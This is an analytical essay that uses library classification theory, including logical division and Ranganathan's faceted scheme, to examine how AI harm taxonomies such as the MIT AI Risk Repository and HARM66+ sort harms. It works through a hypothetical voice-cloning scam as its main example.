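# What library classification theory teaches about organizing categories of AI harm

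## What is a classification scheme for, and why do AI harms need one?

A classification scheme is a set of categories that someone makes for a purpose, with rules for placing things in them. Libraries use the best-known ones. The American librarian Melvil Dewey published his Decimal Classification in 1876, and librarians have argued ever since about how such schemes should work and which readers they serve badly. Library classification theory came out of that argument. Its ideas are disputed, and the evidence for them is mixed.

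AI harm taxonomies are much younger than library classifications. An AI harm taxonomy is a classification scheme for the harms, hazards or risks of AI systems, such as a wrongful arrest after a false face match, or fraud with a cloned voice. Researchers, regulators and the people who keep databases of AI accidents all make these taxonomies. In the AI field, the word "taxonomy" covers any such scheme, not just a tree like those in biology. Mazzocchi, in *Knowledge organization system (KOS)*, uses it almost as broadly, for any ordered grouping of items by particular features. The makers of AI harm taxonomies keep meeting problems that librarians know well: some harms belong in several categories, some categories reflect their makers' prejudices, and some new harms fit no existing category.

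The purpose is the easiest part of the definition to forget. Hjørland's *Facet analysis* quotes a logic textbook by William Parry and Edward Hacker that divides animals into those weighing less than ten grams, those weighing between ten and twenty, and so on. The classes never overlap, but they are of little use except for shipping animals. A harm taxonomy can fail in the same way if its categories are accurate and distinct but hardly anyone needs them.

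### One book, three shelf numbers

Libraries use two tools to organize books by topic, and one book can show how they differ. O'Neil's *Weapons of math destruction* (2016) warns that the mathematical models used in university admissions, hiring, lending and criminal justice threaten democracy and widen inequality. The public library in Sacramento, California, shelves the book at Dewey number 005.7, which QUT Library's guide *Useful Call Numbers* lists as data in computer systems.

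The same catalogue record has five subject headings, which are standard phrases for topics. Two cover the social and the political aspects of big data in the United States. The other three cover American democracy, American social conditions in the twenty-first century, and the ethics of mathematical models of social indicators. All five are about society, politics or morals, yet the book is shelved with the computer books.

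A copy of a book can have only one classification number, because the number works as its address, but the book can have several subject headings that describe it. Tulane University's *LCSH Introduction* tells its cataloguers that headings generally cover only topics that take up a fifth of the work or more.

Other libraries shelve O'Neil's book at different numbers. A catalogue shared by a group of Colorado libraries lists five copies, four at 006.312, the number for data mining with AI techniques, and one at 005.7. In Darebin, a part of Melbourne, the book is in the social sciences, at 303.4834. OCLC (2013), which publishes the Dewey scheme, reserves that number for computers as a cause of social change. None of these choices is plainly a mistake. Dewey divides knowledge by discipline first, so the consequences of computing are spread across the library, with computer law at 343.0999 and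 financial computer crime at 364.168.

A library book gets a single address because a physical copy can be in only one place, not because of anything about its subject. The Colorado libraries got O'Neil into two places only by owning five copies. UC Berkeley's *Faceted Classification*, a textbook chapter, explains the limit with shirts. A department store arranges its shirts by one property, usually style, and sorts by colour and size within that, so a customer who cares only about white shirts has to walk from pile to pile. An online shop sorts descriptions of shirts, which can be reordered at every click. A database of AI harms also holds descriptions, so if its makers allow each harm only one category, that limit is their choice.

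### Harm, hazard, risk and incident

People who write about AI safety use "hazard", "risk", "harm" and "incident" loosely, but the differences matter for the rest of this report. Suppose a hospital runs a chatbot that sometimes gives the wrong dose of a drug. The faulty chatbot is a hazard, a source of possible damage. The risk is the possibility that a patient will take a wrong dose and suffer for it, and we can try to estimate its probability and severity. If a patient does fall ill, the illness is a harm, which means damage to someone or something. The event itself is an incident. A near miss, such as a pharmacist catching the wrong dose in time, is also an incident.

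CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI harm more broadly, as any case in which someone or something experiences "harm (or potential for harm)" directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. This definition includes the dose that the pharmacist caught. CSET then asks its users to separate harm that occurred from harm that may occur, which restores most of the distinction made from the start by the narrower usage, in which harm means actual damage.

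Many taxonomies mix the four. For example, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, has six main groups, including Information Hazards, Misinformation Harms and Malicious Uses. The first is named for a source of damage, the second for the damage itself, and the third for something people do. One event can therefore belong to two groups. If a swindler has a language model write false medical advice and a reader follows it and falls ill, the swindler's act is a malicious use and the reader's illness is a misinformation harm.

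Weidinger's group published a revised scheme in 2023. Five of its six categories have names that end in "harms", and Malicious Use is still the exception.

Mixing sources of harm with harm already done causes little trouble in the chapter headings of a long paper, since a reader who wants the part about fraud can still find it. It becomes a problem when somebody counts the entries in each group, because adding those counts together gives a total that doesn't measure anything in particular.

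### What people do with AI harm taxonomies

The simplest use of a classification scheme is to record what has gone wrong. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases in which AI systems did damage or nearly did. Its *List of taxonomies* has three schemes that outside groups contributed. CSET's is for policymakers and records details such as the sector in which the system was used. Goals, Methods, and Failures is for people who want to know the technical cause, and it records what the system was for, which technology it used and how that technology failed. If a driverless car hits a cyclist, a transport official will want the CSET record and an engineer will want the Goals, Methods, and Failures record. The third scheme comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which has a different main use.

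Developers also use taxonomies to plan safety tests. In red teaming, testers attack a model to find out what harmful things it will do, and they use a list of categories to decide what to try. Ai2's list shows how much these taxonomies can differ. The safety company ActiveFence reviewed language models under four headings: hate, misinformation, self-harm and suicide, and child abuse. Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming paper had 20 tags, including fraud, weapons and animal abuse, plus one for "Other" and one for invalid attempts. A model that helps with fraud could pass a test based on ActiveFence's headings because none of them covers fraud.

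Lawmakers need categories to say who must report what. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents" to the authorities, and its definition of the term amounts to a small taxonomy. The definition covers death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under this requirement, providers don't have to report an event outside these categories, even if the people affected consider it serious.

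The last use is to map research. The MIT AI Risk Repository gathers risks from many documents and sorts them so that readers can see what the literature covers. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human, an AI or something else is responsible for a risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment. A separate Domain Taxonomy has 23 subject areas, such as discrimination and misinformation.

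The four jobs make different demands, which makes it hard for one scheme to do them all. A legal category needs a boundary clear enough for a company to tell whether an event falls inside it. Someone who maps research would rather have a vague category than leave out a risk that nobody has defined well yet. Testers need categories for harm that has not happened yet, so an incident database that leaves out such harm would be a poor guide for them.

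### Enumerative, faceted and hierarchical

A classification scheme can be both hierarchical and faceted, though discussions of how to arrange categories often treat these as alternatives. UKOLN's *Bibliographic Management*, a factfile from a British centre for digital libraries, lists enumerative, faceted and hierarchical classification as three separate types. "Hierarchical" means that broad categories contain narrower ones, while "enumerative" and "faceted" describe where the compound categories come from.

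An enumerative scheme lists every category ready-made, including compound ones, while a faceted scheme lists only simple values, which the classifier combines as needed. Hjørland compares this combining to building with Meccano parts. A facet is one aspect by which people describe things, and it has its own list of values. Hudon, in *Facet*, favours a dictionary definition with the example of dividing people by the single characteristic of age, which gives a facet consisting of children, adolescents and adults.

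The MIT repository illustrates the difference. Responsible entity, intent and timing have three values each, including "other", and there are 23 domains. That makes 32 values to define, which combine into 3 × 3 × 3 × 23 = 621 possible descriptions. An enumerative scheme that drew the same distinctions would need up to 621 entries, although in practice its makers would drop combinations that make no sense.

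A hierarchy is an arrangement in which each category divides into narrower ones. The Library of Congress divides all knowledge into 21 basic classes, and under N, for art, it has NA for architecture and NB for sculpture. That scheme is both hierarchical and enumerative, which may be why people confuse the two ideas. A faceted scheme can also have a hierarchy inside each facet. The Art & Architecture Thesaurus, a vocabulary for describing artworks and buildings, has seven facets, each with a strict hierarchy, according to UC Berkeley's chapter. In the materials facet, for instance, patent leather is several levels down, under processed animal material, which is under biological material. So the opposite of "faceted" is "enumerative", not "hierarchical", and there are hierarchical and flat schemes of both kinds.

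| | Flat | Hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| **Enumerative** | Anthropic's 20 red-teaming tags | Library of Congress Classification; the 2021 DeepMind scheme, with three or four harms under each of its six groups |
| **Faceted** | Entity, intent and timing in the MIT AI Risk Repository | Art & Architecture Thesaurus |

Real schemes don't always stay within one type. Dewey's began as an enumerative scheme and took on some faceted features over time, as Mazzocchi notes, while the Library of Congress Classification has remained essentially enumerative. The table also doesn't specify how many categories one item may have. O'Neil's book has five subject headings and one shelf number in the same catalogue, and a flat list of tags can allow one tag per item or ten.

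### Classifying documents and classifying events

Librarians and harm researchers can share all of this vocabulary, but they apply it to different things. Frické (2011), in *Faceted Classification*, imagines an antique dealer who also writes books about antiques. "19th Century French Chair" can describe a chair in her shop or, in a library catalogue, the subject of one of her books. The difference is easy to miss because the concepts are identical, and Frické notes that librarians often arrange the books themselves by topic.

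The two kinds of classification follow different rules, though. A document can have several topics even when nothing in the world belongs to more than one of them. Frické's example is a chapter of Pliny's *Natural History* about lynxes, sphinges, crocutes, the unicorn and the basilisk, among other beasts. The chapter is about both sphinges and crocutes, although no animal is both.

A library classifies documents about subjects. An AI harm taxonomy usually classifies events, possible events or the outputs of a model, so it is closer to classifying goods in a shop than books in a library. Events are harder to sort than goods because one event can cause several losses, as when a wrongful arrest deprives a man of his liberty and then his job. But each loss is a fact about the world, and a record that omits one is wrong in a way that a catalogue record with a missing heading is not. The library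 rule that a topic should fill at least a fifth of a work to get a heading makes sense for books but not for incidents, where a death has to be recorded even if it takes up one line of a long report. The unit of classification also differs, since a librarian treats ten newspaper articles about one crash as ten documents, while somebody counting crashes has to count them as one.

Classification matters here because people treat counts of AI incidents as a measure of how much harm is occurring. The counts are partly meant to be used this way, since CSET gives "directing resources to where prevention is needed most" as one reason to analyse AI harms. The stakes are lower in a library, where a reader browsing the shelves may miss a book in an odd place but can still look it up by title, and nobody treats the number of books at 005.7 as a measure of how much data the world's computers hold.

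Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, of which 50 involve only fraud, 20 involve only a breach of privacy, and 30 involve both. Fraud therefore occurs in 80 incidents and privacy breaches in 50. If the rules allow one category per incident and assign the mixed cases to fraud, the totals are 80 for fraud and 20 for privacy. If the rules assign them to privacy, the totals are 50 and 50. An official dividing a budget would see a different problem depending on which rule was used. Better rules would not remove every distortion. CSET points out that tangible harms, such as injuries and financial losses, are easier to detect than intangible ones, so they are likely to be overrepresented in any count.

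The MIT repository doesn't fit neatly into either of the two kinds of classification. Its entries are risks taken from documents, so a risk that many authors discuss can appear many times. Counting the entries for a risk therefore measures how much attention writers have paid to it, much as counting books would. The AI Incident Database applies the same categories to incidents, where a count is supposed to measure how often something went wrong.

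## What happens when every AI harm gets one place in a tree?

Logicians worked out rules for building trees of categories long before librarians needed them. Their method, called logical division, is to split a class into subclasses, then split those, and stop when the classes are narrow enough. Plato used an earlier version to look for definitions, splitting a broad kind in two, then choosing one half and splitting that. Medieval students learned a later version from diagrams called Trees of Porphyry.

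### The rules of logical division

Frické, in *Logical division*, takes four rules from a logic textbook that John Toohey published in 1918:

- The subclasses must exclude each other, so that nothing belongs to two of them.
- Together they must cover the whole class, with nothing left over.
- Each division must use only one principle, such as age or nationality.
- Each step must be small, so that the tree doesn't skip a level.

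Toohey illustrates a bad division by sorting men into Americans, Englishmen, Irishmen, Frenchmen, Germans, mechanics and artists. Five of these are nationalities and two are occupations, so a French artist belongs in two places. This fault is called cross-classification, and librarians commit it too. The London Education Classification divided the people being educated into teenagers, adults, older people, parents and housewives, which mixes age with family and occupation.

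The one-principle rule exists mainly to protect the rule that subclasses must not overlap. Frické argues that if we classify people only by nationality, we know in advance that the classes won't overlap. If we add occupations as classes, there may be no overlap for years because no French artist has turned up, but the first one who does will belong to two classes.

He is a little too confident about nationality, because a woman with an Irish and an American passport fits two classes even though the division uses only one principle. Logical division puts each thing in one class when the thing has a single value for the chosen principle. That is usually true of a triangle's sides or a shirt's size, but an AI incident can easily cause two kinds of loss.

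Covering everything is also harder outside mathematics. Frické considers dividing vertebrates into mammals, birds, reptiles and fish, which leaves out frogs unless someone adds a fifth class for everything else. Splitting a class into a thing and its opposite, such as fraud and not-fraud, always satisfies both rules but is clumsy. The Victorian logician Stanley Jevons made fun of dividing the counties of England into Middlesex and not-Middlesex, then not-Middlesex into Surrey and not-Surrey, and so on.

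A tree can still use two principles if it uses them at different levels. We could divide men by nationality first and then divide each nationality by occupation, and the French artist would have one place, under French. But the artists would then be scattered among five nationalities. *Principles of division* quotes Vanda Broughton, who calls the things an arrangement scatters "distributed relatives". Every tree has some, though its makers can choose which things to scatter.

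### A cloned voice in seven domains

In a hypothetical case, a fraudster finds clips of a woman's voice online, clones the voice with an AI tool, phones her father and gets $15,000 from him. This resembles real cases such as *Incident 1217* in the AI Incident Database, in which a woman in Hillsborough County, Florida, reportedly lost the same sum to callers using a clone of her daughter's voice.

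The MIT AI Risk Repository is a good test case because it has a broad tree of subjects and a clear rule for using it. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) divides AI risks into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. These domains contain 24 subdomains, including one added later for risks from several AI systems interacting.

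The cloned voice fits most obviously under malicious actors and misuse. That domain has a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, whose definition includes impersonating a trusted person for money. (The paper numbers this subdomain 4.3, while the project's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, numbers it 4.2.) The case could also fit subdomain 4.1, on disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale, because the paper's long description of 4.1 mentions phishing messages that use the cloned voice of a loved one. But the short definition of 4.1 is about large-scale campaigns, and this fraudster made one phone call.

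The argument for placing the case under privacy and security is weaker and concerns a different victim, the daughter, who never agreed to let anyone copy her voice. Subdomain 2.1 covers AI systems that leak or infer personal information without consent, and its definition mentions identity theft. It is debatable whether a voice in public clips counts as sensitive information, but a privacy regulator would probably want to know about the case.

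The father lost money by acting on a false belief, and subdomain 3.1, on misinformation, covers material harm of this kind. However, its definition is limited to AI systems that mislead people "inadvertently", so only the fraudster's intention excludes this case. If an AI assistant had mistakenly told the father that his daughter needed $15,000, and he had sent it to a stranger, he would have had the same false belief and the same loss, and the case would belong under misinformation.

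The remaining domains are easier to rule out. The human-computer interaction domain includes the abuse of people's trust in AI systems, but the father trusted his daughter and didn't know he was listening to an AI. The cloning tool worked as its makers intended, so the case is not a system failure either.

When a risk fits several domains, Slattery and colleagues put it in the single most relevant one. A voice-cloning scam has to go under malicious actors and misuse, and I doubt many people would choose differently. But the daughter's lost control over her voice and the father's distress then get no separate entries. *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, lists both financial loss and emotional distress for the Florida case. As with the two passports, one event has two values under the same principle, because money and distress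 are both kinds of loss.

### Why the Repository has two taxonomies

Slattery and colleagues wanted to combine the existing classifications of AI risk into a single system, but found that they were of two sorts. Some grouped risks by how, when or why they arise, while others listed particular hazards and harms without their causes. A category such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake" doesn't match "Noisy Training Data", and neither fits neatly inside the other. So the team built a Causal Taxonomy and a Domain Taxonomy that intersect, and tried to place each risk in both.

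The history of the Causal Taxonomy illustrates the one-principle rule. The team began with a 2016 scheme by Roman Yampolskiy, which divided the ways an AI system could become dangerous by timing and by cause. It had four causes: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, and independently (from within the AI itself). The first two concern intention and the other two where the danger comes from, so an AI system that does damage independently and by mistake could go under either cause.

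The team split cause from intent and tested the result on real entries, which exposed more problems. "Cause" was so broad that it seemed to include intent and timing. "Environment" was supposed to be a kind of intent, but the coders used it only when nobody in particular had acted. The team replaced "cause" with "actor", and then with "entity" after an expert objected that an AI tool is no more an actor than a gun is. The final version has separate divisions for entity, intent and timing, each based on one principle. The team arrived at this by trial and error, and nothing in the paper suggests that they had been reading Toohey.

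Each risk gets exactly one value in each division. If a risk, such as generative models' energy use, could arise both before and after deployment, its timing is "Other". This keeps the values mutually exclusive, but it groups risks that could arise at both times with risks whose timing is unknown.

The Domain Taxonomy, by contrast, has domains that the paper acknowledges overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, is relevant to both misinformation and malicious actors. This is slightly awkward because the paper's introduction criticises other AI risk taxonomies for lacking mutually exclusive categories. The rule that each risk goes in its most relevant domain makes up for the overlap by forcing a choice. One person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where that seemed useful, and the paper acknowledges that this could introduce errors and subjective bias. Who does the coding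 could matter a good deal for disinformation, but hardly matters for a voice-cloning scam.

### Does cause or effect define the domains?

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the paper, describes the Domain Taxonomy as a classification of risks by their effects. The cloned voice example suggests otherwise, because the fraudster's intention decided its domain. The team's cross-tabulation of domains with causes, which records how the source documents present each risk, allows a broader test. The table below gives the figures for nine of the subdomains.

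| Subdomain | Caused by humans | Intentional | Unintentional | Both human-caused and intentional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 15% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | 27% | 14% | 53% | 12% |
| 2.2 AI system vulnerabilities and attacks | 77% | 73% | 15% | 67% |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | 2% | 10% | 71% | 2% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 70% | 90% | 0% | 66% |
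| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 85% | 1% | 75% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 79% | 81% | 1% | 75% |
| 6.1 Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 72% | 38% | 28% | 38% |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 7% | 69% | 15% | 2% |

Unintentional risks make up no more than 1% of any of the three subdomains of malicious actors and misuse (4.1 to 4.3). We would expect this if a risk had to be intentional to be included. If the category were instead defined by effects, such as deaths from weapons, we would expect it to contain some accidents.

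The percentages alone can't prove this, because a category could contain mostly deliberate acts simply because of its subject. Attacks on AI systems (2.2) are human and intentional nearly as often as fraud is, although their domain, privacy and security, also includes accidental leaks. Dangerous capabilities (7.2) are mostly intentional too, but in the documents, nearly all of that intent is attributed to the AI systems.

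The definitions are better evidence. The MIT AI Risk Initiative describes the domain as intentional misuse by bad actors, and all three subdomain definitions begin with people "using AI systems" to do something. The paper also discusses autonomous weapons that malfunction and cause unintended harm. Slattery and colleagues accept that this risk goes beyond malicious actors and misuse, but they keep such weapons in the domain because they mostly see the risks as the result of purposeful human decisions. So cause does define this domain, though not strictly.

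Effect only partly defines the others. Discrimination, loss of privacy and environmental damage are effects. Governance failure and competition between AI developers, both in the socioeconomic domain, are conditions that make harm more likely. Lack of robustness and lack of transparency, in the seventh domain, are faults in a system. Misinformation is an effect limited to certain causes. The top level of the tree therefore mixes at least three principles: what someone meant to do, what people lost, and what was wrong with the technology. The 2024 paper's phrase "hazards and harms" describes it better than "effects" does.

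As a result, the Repository records intention twice, once in the Causal Taxonomy and again in the choice of domain, so filtering the misuse domain for unintentional risks returns almost nothing. Someone who wants all cases of lost money can't filter for them, because neither taxonomy has a field for the type of harm. Slattery and colleagues list economic loss and deaths among the types that future versions could add.

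Whether the mixing is a mistake depends on how seriously we take the rules, and classification theorists disagree about that. Hjørland objects that people who build schemes by logical division treat one kind of classification as the only kind. A classifier can also start with things and group the ones that resemble each other. The Repository's domains came about partly this way. The team took a list of six areas from Weidinger's group at DeepMind, tried to sort real risks into it, and added categories for those that didn't fit.

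Frické is more favorable to logical division, but he doesn't think it works everywhere. Biologists stopped using it to classify living things around the middle of the nineteenth century. Dewey's scheme doesn't follow the rules either, since it puts the collected works of Keats at 820, the number for English literature as a whole, and in none of its subclasses. Frické thinks the method is most promising for classes that people invent for a purpose, such as bands of taxable income or a shop's stock. AI harm categories are also invented for a purpose, so their makers could follow the rules.

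A decent reason not to follow them strictly is that investigators who deal with criminals will want voice cloning, blackmail and malware near each other, and a tree sorted only by effect would separate them. I think mixed principles are tolerable at the top of a tree if its makers publish a rule for choosing between categories, as the Repository's makers do, and if users know that the totals depend on that rule.

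### A tree that aims to have no overlaps

Some researchers hold their harm taxonomies to a stricter standard and design the categories to exclude each other. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) presents one such taxonomy, HARM66+, a tree of 66 harms in three tiers. The top tier has two branches, one for harms to systems such as the environment, infrastructure and society, and one for harms to individual people. Below these are 11 categories, and below those are the 66 harms, each with its own code.

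The cloned voice is a hard test for it. The father is an individual, so his loss belongs in the second branch, under financial or occupational harm. Two of the five entries there are "Loss of Money and Assets" and "Fraud, Scams, or Financial Exploitation". His loss of $15,000 fits both, because the first covers what he lost and the second covers how he lost it. Nearly every successful financial scam is also a loss of money, so the first entry more or less contains the second. Toohey also gives an example of this fault, a division of magazines into scientific, literary and mathematical, even though mathematical magazines are already scientific.

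The other branch also has an entry for fraud, counterfeiting and embezzlement, under economic and corporate harm. If that entry is meant for companies, the father's case doesn't belong there, but the paper lists the 66 harms without defining each one. A fraud on a family business could reasonably go in either branch.

Political oppression appears in both branches too, once as a harm to society and once as a harm to individuals. If a government uses face recognition to find and jail a dissident, both entries apply. The makers have a good defence here, because the event causes two harms and each has its own place. The dissident loses her liberty, and everyone else loses some of their freedom to protest. Categories that exclude each other when applied to single harms can still overlap when applied to whole events. This defence also works for the father and daughter, who lost different things,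 but not for the father's money, which is one loss to one man.

The oddest entry in HARM66+ is "AI and Automation Harm", which sits among the digital and technological harms, beside others such as surveillance and exposure to cyberattack. It is defined by the source of the harm, while most of the others are defined by the damage or the victim. HARM66+ is meant for other technologies as well as AI, so the entry has some use in separating AI from the rest. But when someone applies the tree to AI systems, every case fits this entry.

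Khan and Prithula tested each category by asking whether removing it would leave some harms that the tree could no longer express without losing moral meaning. Every category passed, and they concluded that each captures something distinct. The test can show that a category isn't redundant, but it can't show that categories don't overlap. In Toohey's list of nationalities and occupations, removing "artists" would lose the fact that some Englishmen are artists, and removing "Frenchmen" would lose the nationality of some mechanics. Both classes would pass the test, even though a French artist belongs to both.

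Khan and Prithula report that the tree accommodates the harms in more than 1,500 AI incidents, and they also tried it on the imagined harms in 16 works of science fiction. This is evidence that the tree leaves out few harms, but its categories could still overlap.

In the example of the tree in use, a single harm is linked to several categories, despite the aim of giving each harm one place. An automated system makes decisions about students' education, so the students lose control over those decisions. This harm is linked directly to loss of individual control, less directly to cognitive manipulation, and conditionally to algorithmic discrimination. Checks for breach of trust and failures of due process are then suggested. This seems useful for noticing neglected problems, and it is a sensible way to review a school's plans. However, it is close to tagging, and the codes it produces would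 be hard to count.

Khan and Prithula list comparable reporting among the benefits of their taxonomy. Suppose two banks each have 100 scams like the one against the father, but one records them as loss of money and the other as fraud. A regulator comparing the reports would conclude that only the second bank had a problem with fraud. A short note saying that losses from fraud belong under fraud would fix this, much as the word "inadvertently" keeps deliberate deception out of the Repository's misinformation subdomain.

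### What trees do well

The strongest practical argument for giving each harm one place is that the counts add up. In the Repository's 2024 paper, disinformation and surveillance make up 6% of the risks, cyberattacks and weapons 5%, and fraud 5%, which together give the 16% for malicious actors and misuse. The seven domains total 99% because of rounding. The paper also gives the share of documents that mention each domain. Because one document can mention several domains or subdomains, the domain shares total 455%, and a domain's share can't be calculated by adding those of its subdomains.

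A flat list with one choice per item would also add up to 100%. The tree adds totals at more than one level, so a minister can look at seven numbers and an analyst at 24, and the two sets will roughly agree. They can agree without being accurate, since the totals would match just as well if every case involving both fraud and privacy went under fraud.

A tree also gives people one place to look. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a tool that uses the domains to connect separate collections, so a researcher who opens a domain sees its risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. This saves researchers a lot of time if they guess the right domain. But someone researching the misuse of people's voices might start with privacy and miss a scam filed only under fraud.

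Inheritance is a less obvious advantage. Frické points out that if all magazines are periodicals, then once we know that *Vogue* is a magazine, we know it is a periodical without recording that separately. Categories can inherit rules too. If a regulator requires companies to report all fraud, the duty automatically covers voice cloning and any new kind of fraud added to the tree later. This is also the best argument for Toohey's rule about small steps, because every extra level is another place to attach a fact or a rule.

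A parent category can safely pass down a rule, though, only if the rule makes sense for everything below it, and a category that groups things by bad intent will contain some very minor offences. If a law required companies to tell the police about everything under malicious actors and misuse, the rule might be reasonable for weapons and voice cloning, but subdomain 4.3 includes plagiarism with AI, so companies would also have to report students who had a chatbot write their essays.

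A simple tree probably helps most in forms and laws, although there is less direct evidence for this. A bank employee reporting a scam can choose "fraud" from a short list and then "impersonation" from a second one, without learning the whole scheme. Small sets of categories also make it possible to compare laws. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announces that MIT researchers, working with CSET, have mapped more than 1,000 AI governance documents to several taxonomies, including one of AI risks. This shows that researchers can use such categories to study the law, but not that regulators should write them into it.

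Legal categories don't always need to exclude each other. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes both death and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and an AI failure at a power station could cause both. Article 73 gives the company no more than two days to report the disruption and no more than ten to report a death. Because the incident can belong to both categories, the company has to meet the shorter deadline. If the law allowed only one category per incident, the company could classify it as a death and have eight more days to report it.

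## How does a faceted classification work?

The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan (1892–1972) saw a problem with Dewey's scheme, which gives each item only one place. A book on the anatomy of flowering plants could go under plant anatomy or under flowering plants, and Dewey had no theory for choosing between them. Satija (2017), in *Colon Classification (CC)*, reports that Ranganathan thought this defeated the purpose of classifying.

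Ranganathan also complained that enumerative schemes can't accommodate future subjects. In a 1951 passage that Hjørland quotes, he allowed that a ready-made list might suit a body of knowledge that had stopped growing. But knowledge branches at unpredictable points, so nobody can list new subjects in advance or tell what they will be related to.

In 1924, while studying librarianship in London, S. R. Ranganathan watched a salesman at Selfridge's department store build one toy after another from a single Meccano kit. This gave him the idea of listing only simple concepts, like the kit's strips and blocks, and joining them with punctuation marks, like its nuts and bolts. He developed the scheme at the library of Madras University, and the Madras Library Association published it in 1933 as the Colon Classification. It went through seven editions, the last in 1987.

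### Building a number from five categories

In the early editions, each main class had its own names for its facets, such as "problem" or "substance". In the fourth edition, in 1952, Ranganathan said that all these facets belonged to five fundamental categories: personality, matter, energy, space and time. Space and time have their usual meanings. Energy covers actions and processes, such as teaching or medical treatment. Matter at first meant what a thing is made of, and he later widened it to include a thing's properties. Personality is roughly what the subject is mainly about, such as an animal in zoology or an organ of the body in medicine.

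Suppose a librarian has a report on research into the X-ray treatment of tuberculosis of the lungs, carried out in India in the 1950s. The librarian starts with L, for medicine, and adds one piece at a time to get L,45;421:6;253:f.44'N5. The punctuation mark in front of each piece shows its category.

| Piece | Category | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| L | (main class) | Medicine |
| ,45 | Personality | Lungs |
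| ;421 | Matter | Tuberculosis |
| :6 | Energy | Treatment |
| ;253 | Matter again | X-rays |
| :f | Energy again | Research |
| .44 | Space | India |
| 'N5 | Time | 1950s |

Matter and energy each appear twice because Ranganathan allowed categories to recur, in what he called rounds. Removing pieces from the right-hand end of the number broadens the subject. Without the last two pieces, the number covers research of this kind in any country and period, and L,45 alone covers everything medical about the lungs.

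Before the fourth edition, the colon was the only mark for joining facets, so librarians had to add an extra colon for each facet they left out. The number for libraries in the twentieth century was 2::::N, and one colon too many could put a book on the wrong shelf. With a separate mark for each category, the number is 2'N. More complicated subjects still have forbidding numbers, which Satija compares to long algebraic equations. He cites a "very favorable" estimate that 24% of Indian libraries used the scheme in the 1960s, and says that no new library is adopting it.

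### Five categories or thirteen?

Personality is the hardest category to identify. Ranganathan advised picking out the time, space, energy and matter first, then calling whatever remained personality. Satija says this doesn't always work. The same thing can also belong to different categories in different disciplines or editions of the scheme. Gold is matter in the study of coins but personality in chemistry, and a country is space in most of the social sciences but personality in history and law. In the number above, tuberculosis has a semicolon because the seventh edition classes diseases as matter. The sixth edition classed them as energy, so tuberculosis would have had a colon.

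British librarians formed the Classification Research Group in London in 1952. The group adopted Ranganathan's method but mostly did not use his five categories. One member, Brian Vickery, proposed 13 categories for science and technology in 1960: substance or product, organ, constituent, structure, shape, property, object of action (such as a patient or a raw material), action, operation, process, agent, space, and time. The group also influenced the second edition of the Bliss Classification, a general library scheme whose first volumes came out in 1977. ISKO's encyclopedia article *Bliss Bibliographic Classification second edition (BC2)* gives the number of major categories in this scheme as nine but lists ten. The editors added another, relation, when they reached mathematics.

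Librarians dispute the number of categories, partly because they disagree about whether a fixed set exists to be discovered. Ranganathan held that there were "five and only five". Hjørland suggests that Vickery's longer list may imply that the world has no fixed set. Hudon notes that Vickery himself called such categories a provisional guide.

Librarians also use "category" both for what a thing is and for the role it plays. Hudon gives the example of straw, which is an entity in botany, a material in construction and a product in agriculture. A list of what things are can be very short, but a list of roles tends to grow as people apply it to more fields. Ranganathan's rounds make categories even harder to count. In literature, he used personality four times, for language, form, author and work. Another librarian could give those four facets separate names and claim more categories while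 drawing the same distinctions.

The choice of list of categories may matter less when classifying a single field. In *The Construction of a Faceted Classification for a Special Subject*, Foskett describes three schemes from the 1950s. He based the food technology scheme on Ranganathan's categories, but worked out the facets for container manufacture and occupational safety from the subjects themselves. He was certain that the second method would have given him the same facets for food.

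### From a pile of titles to a scheme

Foskett's scheme for occupational safety and health is worth examining in detail because it classifies writing about harm. Foskett and Jack Mills, the chief editor of the new Bliss scheme, both belonged to the Classification Research Group. Mills (2004) argues in *Faceted Classification and Logical Division in Information Retrieval* that a faceted classification is the only viable way to make finding information predictable. According to the introduction to the Bliss scheme, a classification needs terms sorted into facets, an arrangement within each facet, a citation order, a filing order, a notation and an index. Classifiers produce these in roughly that order.

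Foskett began with the titles of articles, such as "The guarding of machines used by blind workers" and "Registration of accidents in nuclear reactors". The first title contains a means of protection, a source of danger and a class of worker. As he read more titles, the same kinds of thing recurred, and he grouped them into six facets: special classes of workers, industries, sources of hazards, accidents and diseases, prevention, and organisation and administration. He admitted that the last was a miscellany, but he included it because articles on subjects like registration had to go somewhere.

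He then filled the facets with terms from reference works, taking many of the hazards from a model safety code by the International Labour Office. He thought it was a waste of time to hunt for every possible term, since nobody could ever find them all. He cared more about leaving room in the codes for new terms.

The next step is to arrange each facet, dividing large ones into smaller groups, called arrays, which follow the rules of logical division. A facet of persons might have one array by age and another by religion. Values in the same array exclude each other, since nobody can be both a child and middle-aged, but values from different arrays can combine, as in "Hindu children". Toohey's French artist likewise gets one value for nationality and another for occupation.

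The order of terms within a list is often arbitrary. Foskett put general terms before their subdivisions, and mining near the front because of its importance, but he saw no reason why fire should come before electricity. Where he found no better order, he accepted alphabetical order. The Bliss editors listed the parts of the body from head to foot.

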